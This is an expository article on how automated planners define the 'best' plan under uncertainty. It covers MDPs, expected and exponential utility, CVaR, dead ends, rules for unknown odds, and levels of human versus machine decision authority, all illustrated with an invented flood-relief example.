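# What makes an automated plan the best one when outcomes are uncertain and people and machines share the decision

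## What is judged when a plan is called the best?

Automated planning is the part of computer science that deals with programs that choose actions in advance. These programs, called planners, take a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and some account of what people want, and return a course of action. Planners route vehicles, direct robots and show pilots how to avoid a collision. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) lists AI planning, decision analysis, operations research, control theory and economics among the disciplines that have worked on planning under uncertainty, often from different assumptions.

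A plan is a set of actions chosen in advance, possibly with branches for what may happen. An outcome is the result of carrying it out. Early AI planners searched for plans guaranteed to reach a goal, which made success easy to recognise. Once actions can fail, one plan has several possible outcomes, and the planner needs a rule, called an optimality criterion, for ranking one spread of outcomes above another.

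Someone has to choose the criterion for the best plan before the computing starts, because the facts of the situation do not determine it. In their survey, Boutilier and colleagues use the example of an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory, and that succeeds in moving to the next room on 90% of its attempts. An engineer could ask whether the robot's actions guarantee a goal, whether they maximise some score over their possible effects, or whether they reach the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disasters. Boutilier and colleagues treat the choice among these tests as part of specifying the problem.

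### Three ways to reach a clinic

In an invented example, a relief team has to get medicine to a clinic after a flood, and it measures results by the number of patients treated. The short road crosses a bridge that the water may have weakened, with a 0.9 probability that the bridge is sound. The team's planner must compare three plans.

| Plan | Bridge sound (probability 0.9) | Bridge weak (probability 0.1) |
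|---|---|---|
| A: cross the bridge | 100 patients treated | 0 patients treated, vehicle lost |
| B: take the detour | 60 patients treated | 50 patients treated |
| C: send half the load each way, in two vehicles | 80 patients treated | 25 patients treated |

The detour does a little worse when the bridge is weak, since water high enough to damage the bridge also slows traffic on the road around it. Plan C's result is the average of A's and B's. If the bridge is sound, A treats the most patients and B the fewest. If it is weak, the order reverses. No plan is best in both columns, so the table alone doesn't determine which plan is best.

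### From plans to policies

Each plan in the table involves a single choice, made before anyone sets off. Most planning problems involve a series of choices, with new information arriving between them. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that a fixed sequence of actions may rarely run as expected when chance interferes. They instead use policies, which are complete plans that specify an action for every situation in a model. A policy that included the sequence "drive to the bridge, cross, unload" would also specify what to do if a tree had fallen on the approach road or the engine would not start.

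The usual model for computing policies is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the cost or reward of each step. "Markov" means that the present state is assumed to contain everything from the past that helps predict the future. Boutilier and colleagues stress that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the bridge's strength depends on how long it has stood under water, the modeller can include that time in the state.

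Every such addition makes the model bigger. The office robot's model has six features: the robot's location, the tidiness of the laboratory, and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee. These give 400 states, and each further yes-or-no fact would double that number. According to *Planning in Stochastic Environments with Goal Uncertainty* (2018), the computing time for goal-reaching problems grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of variables. Planners for large problems therefore often use approximations, and may return a policy that is worse than the best one in the model.

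The goal-reaching form of an MDP is the stochastic shortest path problem. Every step costs something until the team reaches the goal, and nothing after that. "Shortest" means lowest expected cost, where an expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations* (2026) gives the standard equation:

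$$J^*(s)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[c(s,a,s')+J^*(s')\bigr],\qquad J^*(\text{goal})=0$$

Here $J^*(s)$ is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state $s$. For each action $a$, the planner adds the cost of the step, $c$, to the expected cost of continuing from each possible next state $s'$, and averages these sums using the probabilities $P$. It picks the action with the smallest average. Suppose the office robot is one room away from its goal and each attempt to move takes a minute. The first attempt always takes a minute, and one time in ten the robot ends up where it started, so $J^* = 1 + 0.1\,J^*$, or about 1.11 minutes.

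The theory of these problems relies on proper policies, which are policies that reach the goal with probability 1. The standard assumptions are that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting state. The theory also covers discounted models, in which rewards count for less by a fixed factor with each step. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that discounting gives the same total as assuming that the run might stop at each step with a fixed probability. Stopping then counts as reaching the goal, so *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) treats the discounted model as a special case in which all policies are proper.

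These assumptions matter for the flood because a vehicle lost in the river never reaches the clinic. If the model adds a cost for every hour without a delivery, the total for a lost vehicle grows without limit, and any chance of losing it makes the expected cost of crossing infinite. That would rule out Plan A even if the bridge were sound 999 times in 1,000. A modeller who finds that absurd can stop counting when the vehicle is lost and assign the loss a finite cost. The table does something similar by recording 0 patients for the lost load and stopping there. How bad it is to lose a vehicle is a value judgement, and the modeller can make it without noticing, just by picking a standard form.

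*MDP notes*, teaching notes from the University of Washington, observes that "MDP" can stand for a Markov decision process, which is the model of states, actions and probabilities, or a Markov decision problem, which adds a notion of what makes a policy optimal. The abbreviation alone therefore doesn't show whether a standard for judging policies is included.

### When the state is hidden

In an MDP, actions may have uncertain effects, but the current state is always known. The flood case doesn't meet this condition because the bridge is already either sound or weak while the team loads the medicine, and nobody knows which.

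A partially observable MDP handles this by adding observations, along with the probability of making each observation in each state. Because the planner can't be sure of the true state, it keeps a belief state, a probability for every state the world might be in. Its policy assigns an action to each belief state. The 0.9 in the table is the simplest kind of belief state.

Kaelbling and colleagues use four squares in a row to show how a robot's beliefs change. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of those three tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. If it does not then see the goal, the probability that it is in the last square is 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, that probability rises to 0.736. The robot has learned a good deal about its position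 from not seeing the goal, and it now has reason to move west.

Gathering information before acting can therefore be worth the time it takes. A partially observable MDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information, since nearly every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. Stopping to ask the way takes time, for example, and driving into a wall reveals where the wall is. The relief team could send somebody to inspect the bridge, a step that no plan in the table includes. This would delay the medicine but improve the team's odds of choosing well.

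### Four choices behind one word

As the missing inspection shows, calling a plan "best" doesn't specify which plans it was compared with. An optimal policy is optimal among the policies that a particular model can express. The relief team might also hold back the second vehicle in plan C until the first has crossed, but a planner without that option will never recommend it. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, an essay on dividing work between people and computers, makes the same point about route planners. Their routes are mostly the fastest, but an accident or bad weather that the program has no information about can make a route poor or impassable. Cummings also doubts that "optimal" has a clear meaning in such conditions and argues that people short of time are often better served by a robust solution that is good enough and quick to find.

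The best plan also depends on the value put on outcomes. The table counts patients, so it treats a child with pneumonia and an adult with a sprained wrist as equal, and it gives the lost vehicle no weight beyond the load it was carrying. A team with one vehicle and five more villages to supply would want different numbers. Decision theorists use utility, a number for how good an outcome is, scaled so that it also expresses attitude to risk. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford researcher on decision algorithms, traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who set out conditions for rational preference in the 1940s. One condition is that somebody who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cookies must prefer apples to cookies. Anyone whose preferences meet the conditions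 can attach utilities to outcomes and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Utilities are scaled by asking a person to choose between gambles and certain outcomes. Suppose treating nobody has a utility of 0 and treating 100 patients has a utility of 1. If a dispatcher is equally satisfied with treating 50 patients for certain and with an even chance of treating 0 or 100, her utility for 50 patients is 0.5. If she prefers the certain 50, her utility for it is above 0.5, and the more she dislikes the gamble, the higher it is. The patient counts in the table are not yet utilities, because nobody has asked the dispatcher to make these choices.

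Her answer already expresses part of an attitude to uncertainty. That attitude is a further choice, and utility is only one way to express it. A team could instead require a stated probability of treating at least some minimum number of patients, or judge each plan mainly by how badly it could go. Reasonable criteria like these can rank the plans in the same table differently. The kind of uncertainty matters too. Decision theorists call it risk when the probabilities are known, as with the bridge, and ambiguity when they are unknown or in dispute. Kochenderfer lists four things a decision-maker may be unsure of: the effects of its own actions, the state of the environment, how others will respond, and whether its model of the world is right. Of these, the flood table covers only uncertainty about the bridge.

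### Who may commit the team

The remaining question is who may decide. Decision authority is the right to commit the team to an action without anyone else's approval. In a team of people and machines, it is easy to confuse with the level of autonomy, which is how much of an action a machine may carry out without human involvement.

The best-known scale of such levels goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. In the ten-level version that Cummings reproduces, the computer gives no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, a short list or a single suggestion, and the person acts. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts on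 its own. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Suppose the relief team's planner has picked plan A. At level 5, the software may dispatch the vehicle only after the dispatcher agrees, so she holds the authority. She is the overseer, the person who may approve, refuse or override the machine's action. At level 6, she can still veto the dispatch, but if she spends the few minutes allowed for a veto on the radio to the clinic, the vehicle leaves for the bridge without her having decided anything. Cummings observes that the scale deals mostly with who has the final say and far less with how a person and a computer might work on a decision together, and critics have faulted it for that.

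A single number for a whole system's level of automation is also crude. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level. The team's software might read the river gauges and estimate the bridge's condition unaided, but only suggest a plan and leave the driving to people. They argue that the choice of level should depend partly on how serious a decision's consequences are. They also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination tasks.

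Authority can also change which plans are available to the team. If only the district engineer may open the bridge to traffic, and she is three hours away, the dispatcher cannot order plan A as the table describes it. Having the vehicle wait for the engineer and then cross is a different plan, with fewer patients treated.

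## With known odds, is the highest average result the best?

The simplest criterion for the best plan is the highest average result. With a 0.9 probability that the bridge is sound, plan A treats 90 patients on average, plan B 59 and plan C 74.5, so a planner that maximises the average chooses plan A and sends the vehicle over the bridge. That choice has a one in ten chance of leaving the clinic with nothing. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not necessarily justify it, because the average to be maximised under the theorem need not be the average number of patients.

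### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem concerns a person choosing between gambles whose probabilities she knows. Each plan in the flood table is a gamble of this kind. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that her preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, she prefers L to N.
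- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", whatever N is.

They proved that a person whose preferences meet these axioms behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$:

$$L \succ M \iff \mathbb{E}[u(L)] > \mathbb{E}[u(M)]$$

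Conversely, anyone who maximises an expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof builds the utility function from the kind of choice the dispatcher faced earlier, between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best or the worst. Continuity guarantees that for every outcome there is such a gamble she likes equally well, and the chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Independence lets her replace each outcome in a plan with its matching gamble. Every plan then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and she prefers the plan with the higher chance. That chance equals the plan's expected utility.

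Nothing in this argument requires utility to rise in step with the number of patients. A dispatcher who maximises average patients satisfies the axioms, and so does one whose utility is the square root of the number of patients. For her, going from 0 to 25 patients adds 5 units, while going from 75 to 100 adds only 1.3. The two dispatchers can disagree about the same flood. Suppose the chance of a sound bridge drops to 0.7:

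| Plan | Average patients | Average square root |
|---|---|---|
| A: bridge | 70 | 7.00 |
| B: detour | 57 | 7.54 |
| C: split load | 63.5 | 7.76 |

The average still favours A, but square-root utility favours C. Squaring 7.76 gives about 60, so the second dispatcher values plan C, which averages 63.5 patients, the same as treating 60 for certain. Economists call this guaranteed number the certainty equivalent. Plan C can never have a higher average than both A and B, because its average is always midway between theirs. With square-root utility, it is the best plan whenever the bridge's chance of being sound is between about 0.63 and 0.83. At the original 0.9, both dispatchers choose the bridge.

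The second dispatcher is risk averse: she accepts a lower average in return for less uncertainty. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello, 2022) illustrates the choice with a quiz-show contestant who can leave with $500,000 or guess at the last question, with even chances of ending up with $1,000,000 or $32,000. A risk-neutral contestant guesses, because guessing averages $516,000, while a sufficiently risk-averse one takes the $500,000. Both choices can be rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

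### Exponential utility

The utility function that fits most easily into a planner is exponential: $u(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain result $X$ is then

$$\mathrm{CE}_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\lambda X}\bigr]$$

In the flood case, with the bridge at 0.9, raising $\lambda$ moves the choice through all three plans:

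| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 84 | 59 | 73 | A |
| 0.05 | 45 | 59 | 62 | C |
| 0.1 | 23 | 58 | 48 | B |

*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) credits Howard and Matheson (1972) with the first study of MDPs that take attitude to risk into account, and exponential utility was the early focus of that field. Its attraction is computational. Because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, the costs of successive steps multiply, and a planner can work backwards from the goal much as it does for expected cost:

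$$V(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{\lambda c(s,a,s')}\,V(s'),\qquad V(\text{goal})=1$$

For the office robot one room from its goal, with $\lambda = 1$ per minute, the equation becomes $V = e(0.9 + 0.1V)$, which gives $V = 3.36$. Its logarithm, 1.21 minutes, is the certain delay that the planner treats as being as bad as the robot's uncertain one. The expected delay is only 1.11 minutes. Once $\lambda$ reaches about 2.3, $V$ becomes infinite, because the penalty for a long delay grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks. A very cautious planner of this type can therefore rate every policy as infinitely bad, even when all of them reach the goal.

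Exponential utility also keeps the attitude to risk constant. Adding 1,000 patients to every result leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner needn't track how many the team has already treated. Real attitudes may shift, though, and Alnazer and colleagues discuss decision-makers who become more willing to take risks as they grow richer. To handle them, or the square-root dispatcher, a planner must add the running total to the state, which makes the model much larger.

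Alnazer and colleagues bring utility functions into hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, in which a program breaks a large task into smaller ones until every step can be carried out directly. Their example is a building that can draw electricity from its own renewable sources or from utility companies whose prices change. They give each action a probability distribution over costs and define the best plan as the one with the highest expected utility. Earlier HTN planners maximised the chance of success or of staying within a cost limit, or minimised costs treated as fixed. Alnazer and colleagues mainly offer a framework that makes risk attitude an explicit input, and they suggest how existing planners could be adapted under simplifying assumptions.

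Earlier planners that use a limit aren't risk neutral, although Alnazer and colleagues describe all the earlier planners that way. Maximising the chance of meeting a limit amounts to using a utility of 1 for meeting it and 0 for missing it, which can encourage gambling. A relief team that cares only about treating at least 70 patients would choose the bridge over treating 69 for certain.

### Requirements and dead ends

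A limit can also serve as a filter. A chance constraint is a requirement that a stated condition hold with at least a stated probability, and the planner maximises something else among the plans that pass:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(X\ge m)\ge q$$

If the relief team requires at least 50 patients with probability 0.95, only B passes, since A and C reach 50 only when the bridge is sound. If it requires at least 70 with probability 0.9, B fails because it never treats more than 60. A and C both pass, and A has the higher average. But if an engineer lowered the probability that the bridge is sound from 0.9 to 0.89, no plan would meet this second requirement.

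To compute such a plan, a program can keep the running total in the state, add a bonus to every run that meets the condition, and adjust the bonus until the constraint holds. With the 50-patient requirement, A scores higher when the bonus is below 310 patients, and B scores higher when it is above. At exactly 310 they tie, so the program can mix them. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives at least 50 patients with probability 0.95, as required, and averages 74.5 patients instead of B's 59. But on a day when the coin picks A, the bridge route, the clinic faces a 10% chance of total failure. A team that objects to this has to apply the constraint after the toss, so that whichever plan is picked must meet it on its own.

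The most common yes-or-no condition in planning is reaching the goal, and a vehicle lost in the river never reaches it. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines a dead end as a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal, and works out what "best" could mean when a planner cannot rule out dead ends.

One option is a finite penalty. Someone who remembers on the day that she has a concert ticket for another city can hire a jet or risk a cheap flight with a tight connection. Missing the concert costs her only the ticket, so she takes the cheap flight. Charging a penalty $D$ only at dead ends, however, can produce odd results. Suppose $D$ is 100 and a state's only action costs 10.1, reaching the goal with probability 0.1 and a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is 10.1 + 90 = 100.1, so a state with some hope counts as worse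 than one with none. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by letting the planner give up anywhere for the same price:

$$J(s)=\min\Bigl\{D,\ \min_a\Bigl[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,J(s')\Bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Their other option is an infinite penalty, which they illustrate with an ascent of Everest. Every policy carries some risk of death, so every policy has an infinite expected cost and the planner can't rank them by it. The planner instead maximises the probability of reaching the goal, and uses cost only to choose among policies that tie on that probability.

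This takes two passes. The planner first finds the highest goal probability $P^*$ from every state, by solving

$$P^*(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,P^*(s'),\qquad P^*(\text{goal})=1$$

Loops need care because any value satisfies the equation for a state in which the vehicle only drives in circles. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses the same kind of calculation to detect dead ends, with a cost of −1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step. A state whose best total is 0 is a dead end. In the second pass, the planner keeps only the actions that achieve $P^*$ and multiplies each transition probability by $P^*(s')/P^*(s)$. This gives a model of only the successful runs, in which the planner minimises expected cost as usual.

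*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) compares this criterion, which leaves out failed runs, with one that also gives priority to maximising the probability of reaching the goal but counts the cost of a failed run until the goal becomes unreachable. Suppose two routes up a mountain are equally likely to succeed, but when they fail, one fails on the first day and the other on the twentieth. Only the second criterion counts the extra days spent on the route that fails later.

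Kolobov and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large finite penalty gives the same best policies as an infinite one. With a smaller penalty, the policies can differ sharply. If one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, another costs 3 and always reaches it, and the penalty for failing is 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so minimizing expected cost doesn't favor the action that always succeeds. On 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, a penalty of 500, chosen by inspection, gave policies that were best under both the finite and infinite penalties, and the finite-penalty version ran at least ten times faster. But Kolobov and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose the penalty, so the faster version isn't guaranteed to match the infinite-penalty policies.

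In the flood, a planner that puts delivery of the full load first chooses B, and would do so even if the bridge were almost certainly sound, because no saving in time or gain in patients can make up for any drop in the probability of reaching the goal. This strict priority violates the continuity axiom. It also fits the Everest example poorly, since climbers who put an infinite value on their lives would stay at home. The criterion yields a route up the mountain only because the modeller has already decided that they will climb.

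A compromise called Goal with Utility-Based Semantics ranks every successful run above every failed one, but allows a slightly lower chance of reaching the goal if the saving is large enough. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* derives this trade-off from expected utility. A drawback is that the best action can depend on what has happened so far as well as on the current state.

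### Averaging over the worst cases

Under the 50-patient requirement, plan C's bad result of 25 patients and plan A's bad result of none count as the same failure. The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), makes a difference between them. It is the mean result over a chosen worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\max_z\Bigl\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z-X,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

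The best value of $z$ is the highest result within the worst share of cases. In the worst 20% of cases for plan A, half are weak bridges, where nobody is treated, and half are ordinary successes, where 100 patients are treated, so $z$ is 100. The expected shortfall below 100 across all cases is 10 patients. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 50, so the tail average is 100 − 50 = 50.

| Share of cases | A | B | C |
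|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Worst 20% | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Worst 50% | 80 | 58 | 69 |
| All | 90 | 59 | 74.5 |

Plans A and B tie when the team averages over the worst 22.5% of cases. A team that averages over the worst fifth chooses the detour, and one that averages over the worst quarter chooses the bridge, but nothing about the flood makes a fifth the right share.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that the tail average also equals the ordinary average after an adversary has changed the model's probabilities as harmfully as possible within a set limit. For a 20% tail, the adversary may multiply the probability of any complete run by at most five. The chance of a weak bridge then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the plans average 50, 55 and 52.5 patients, the same as in the 20% row. The limit applies to the whole run, so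 the adversary cannot do its worst at every step. A team that uses a tail average therefore also gets some protection against a wrong estimate of the chance that the bridge is weak, but this doesn't settle how to plan when nobody knows the odds.

### Plans that look wrong halfway

Suppose the relief team can also call a helicopter, which can fly with probability 0.8 and would then treat 120 patients. If the weather grounds it, the team chooses among the three road plans. In the morning, the dispatcher wants the best average over the worst 20% of cases. Those are the days without a helicopter, so she compares the three plans' plain averages on those days (90, 59 and 74.5) and decides to send the vehicle over the bridge if the helicopter cannot fly.

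At noon the weather grounds the helicopter. She applies the same rule to what is left, and the worst 20% of the remaining cases now gives 50, 55 and 52.5, so the detour looks best. Both calculations are correct, and she has learned nothing new about the bridge. Theorists call this time inconsistency.

This conflict between the morning and noon choices complicates computation because planners usually work backwards, settling the last decision first. A planner that applied the 20% rule at noon would choose the detour, and that policy has a tail average of 59 when judged from the morning, instead of 90. Applying the rule afresh at every step at least produces a policy that the dispatcher will still endorse at noon. Chow and colleagues consider this approach very conservative because it allows for the worst at each step.

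They instead made the tail share part of the state. The dispatcher starts the morning with a share of 20%. All of the worst cases involve a grounded helicopter, so the adversary multiplies the probability of that event by five, and the share for the noon decision becomes 5 × 20% = 100%. At 100%, the planner uses the plain average over all cases and keeps to the bridge. Chow and colleagues' algorithm computes the value of each state at a limited number of tail shares and interpolates between them. They claimed that with enough points it would come as close as desired to the best policy for all starting shares at once.

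They tested it on a simulated vehicle crossing a grid of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1 and each collision 40, with later costs discounted. After computing policies from the original map, they shifted the obstacles at random and ran each policy 400 times. The policy optimized for average cost failed more than 120 times. The policy optimized for the worst 11% of cases failed 5 times, and its successful runs cost only about 4% more. The difference is large, but it comes from a single map, and a higher collision cost might well have made the average-cost planner more careful too.

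Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the optimality claim is false, however finely the planner divides the tail shares. In their counterexample, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1, the planner can take a certain 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The goal is the highest average over the worst half of cases. That average is 0 if the planner takes the certain 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the correct value is 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues reports 4, which no policy achieves.

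The backward calculation gets the order of moves wrong. A planner has to commit to a policy before the imagined adversary reweights the probabilities, but the calculation picks a separate best action for every tail share. Because those shares depend on the adversary's weights, the planner in effect chooses after seeing the weights. In the counterexample, it can therefore switch between the gamble and the certain 0 to suit whatever the adversary does.

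Hau and colleagues name a series of later papers that had relied on the method, including work on motion planning for automated vehicles. However, the calculation still gives the right tail average for a fixed policy that does not depend on the tail share. The failure counts on the grid also stand, since Chow and colleagues obtained them by running the policies. A similar decomposition works for value at risk, which is the result at which the worst share ends and the quantity behind a chance constraint. An older approach for tail averages also remains valid. The planner fixes $z$ in the CVaR formula, minimises the expected shortfall below it with the running total in the state, and repeats this for other values of $z$. Researchers had turned away from this approach because a running total can take so many values.

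Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, then asked whether anyone could fix the faster method. They proved that its value for a policy can overstate the true tail average but never understate it. They also found a problem in which starting shares of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to the same state with the same updated share of 50%, yet each requires a different action there. A policy that uses only the state and the current share cannot choose the required action in all three cases. No algorithm can therefore find one such policy that works for every level of caution, and Godbout and Durand recommend computing a separate policy for each level that matters.

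### The case for expected utility

A dispatcher who maximised expected utility would not have changed her mind at noon. The days when the helicopter flies add the same amount to every plan's expected utility, so the best road plan is the same before and after the forecast. This is the independence axiom, and ranking plans by their tail average violates it. The dispatcher prefers B to A on their own, but prefers A to B when each comes with an 80% chance of the helicopter. People who value consistency see this as a strong reason to put caution into the utility function and still rank plans by their average utility.

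Defenders of tail averages can answer that the dispatcher could stick to her morning orders, as organisations often do. They can add that a limit or a tail share is easier to state and check than a utility function, and that banking regulators have adopted CVaR as a standard measure. In experiments such as the Allais paradox, people also make choices that no utility function can reproduce, but a planner need not copy them. The computational advantage of expected utility is also smaller than it looks, because most utility functions of a total require the planner to keep track of the running total.

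Choosing the option with the highest average also makes sense when the decision is repeated many times. Suppose the team faces 100 separate floods and can replace any vehicle it loses. If it always takes the bridge, it will treat about 9,000 patients, and almost certainly more than 8,000, compared with at most 6,000 if it always takes the detour. Good and bad luck tend to balance out over many independent decisions, so being cautious every time means treating far fewer patients overall.

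The argument depends on the team being able to continue. Suppose it has one vehicle that it cannot replace. The team then treats about 900 patients on average before losing the vehicle if it always takes the bridge, compared with 5,900 if it always takes the detour. Choosing the highest average is still sensible here if the planner averages over the whole series of floods and keeps track of whether the vehicle has survived. Losing the vehicle then counts as failing to treat all the patients the team could have treated later, and the bridge is worth the risk only when that number is below 310. The team gets the highest average total by taking the detour until five floods remain, then crossing the bridge every time.

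## What is best when nobody knows the odds?

Suppose no evidence supports the 0.9. No engineer has examined the bridge, nobody kept records of earlier floods, and the relief team knows only what each plan would yield if the bridge is sound and if it is weak. Decision theorists call this extreme form of ambiguity complete ignorance. The uncertainty is only about the bridge, since the dispatcher still values treated patients as she did before.

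She can still discard any plan if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Statisticians call the remaining plans admissible. All three plans in the flood case are admissible, so the test doesn't help her choose. The test can also fail to rule anything out in much larger problems. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies choices in which even unlimited data of the available kind would leave a treatment's effect partly unknown, and proves that every decision rule is admissible in its setting.

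### Four rules for one table

Most of the classical rules for choosing a plan when nobody knows the odds date from around 1950. The statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule ranks plans by their worst result. The equal-probability rule, which treats all states as equally likely when there is no evidence that one is likelier than another, is much older. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) traces its principle to Jacob Bernoulli. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, measures how far a plan's result in each state falls short of the best plan's result in that state. The team picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

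| Plan | Bridge sound | Bridge weak | Worst result | Equal-probability average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bridge | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B: detour | 60 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 40 |
| C: split load | 80 | 25 | 25 | 52.5 | 25 |

Maximin and equal probabilities both favour the detour. Minimax regret favours the split load, C, because its largest shortfall is the smallest of the three plans. C treats 20 fewer patients than A if the bridge is sound and 25 fewer than B if it is weak. If the team could divide the load in any proportion, minimax regret would favour sending four ninths of it over the bridge. The team would then treat about 22 fewer patients than the better of A and B, whether the bridge was sound or weak.

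C's success depends on measuring the shortfall by subtraction. *Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* covers a related rule from theoretical computer science, the competitive ratio, which divides a plan's result by the best possible result. B always achieves at least 60% of the best possible result, C at least 50%, and A may achieve nothing, so B, the detour, wins again.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz added a fourth rule in 1951. It gives a weight $\beta$ to a plan's best result and the rest to its worst:

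$$H(\text{plan})=\beta\cdot\text{best}+(1-\beta)\cdot\text{worst}$$

The scores are $100\beta$ for A, $50+10\beta$ for B and $25+55\beta$ for C. The detour scores highest when $\beta$ is below 5/9, and the bridge scores highest when it is above. At exactly 5/9 all three tie, and C never has the highest score alone. Luce and Raiffa suggest finding the weight by settling a very simple choice first. The dispatcher could compare a plan that treats either 100 patients or nobody, with unknown odds, to a plan that is sure to treat a fixed number. If she is indifferent when that number is 40, her weight is 0.4 and she should send the vehicle round the detour.

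### The plan nobody chooses

Suppose the district now offers plan D, a helicopter that comes only if the bridge is weak. It treats nobody if the bridge is sound and 90 patients if it is weak. The best possible result with a weak bridge therefore rises from 50 to 90, and everyone's regret in that state has to be recalculated:

| Plan | Regret if sound | Regret if weak | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
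| A | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The choice moves from C to B, even though D ranks last. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious fault in minimax regret, because a plan the team rejects shouldn't affect its choice among the others.

An extra option can reasonably change a choice when it gives information about the other options. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon, hears that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs, and switches to steak. He dislikes both new dishes but takes them as a sign of a good kitchen. The helicopter offer might similarly be a sign that district officials distrust the bridge. But minimax regret changes the choice even when the offer reveals nothing, so the restaurant example does not justify that change.

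Comparing the plans two at a time removes the influence of other plans. With only two states, pairwise regret ranks plans exactly as equal probabilities do, so here it ranks B first, then C, then A. But with three states, the preferences can form a cycle. Luce and Raiffa give three acts with results (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

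Some theorists accept that unchosen options can influence a choice. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) treats this influence as a behavioural sign that people perceive ambiguity. This is a theory of how people behave, so a planner's designer still has to decide whether to build the influence in. If the designer does, anyone who can add plans to the menu may be able to change which plan is chosen, even if none of the added plans wins.

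### Milnor's comparison

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, studied such rules through the axioms they satisfy, and he published the comparison in 1954. All four rules rank every plan, ignore the labels on plans and states, and prefer a plan that does better in every state. They differ on four further requirements, as Luce and Raiffa's summary of his results shows:

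| Requirement | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a plan leaves the order of the old ones alone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Adding the same amount to every plan in one state changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A coin toss between two equally good plans is no worse than either | yes | yes | no | yes |

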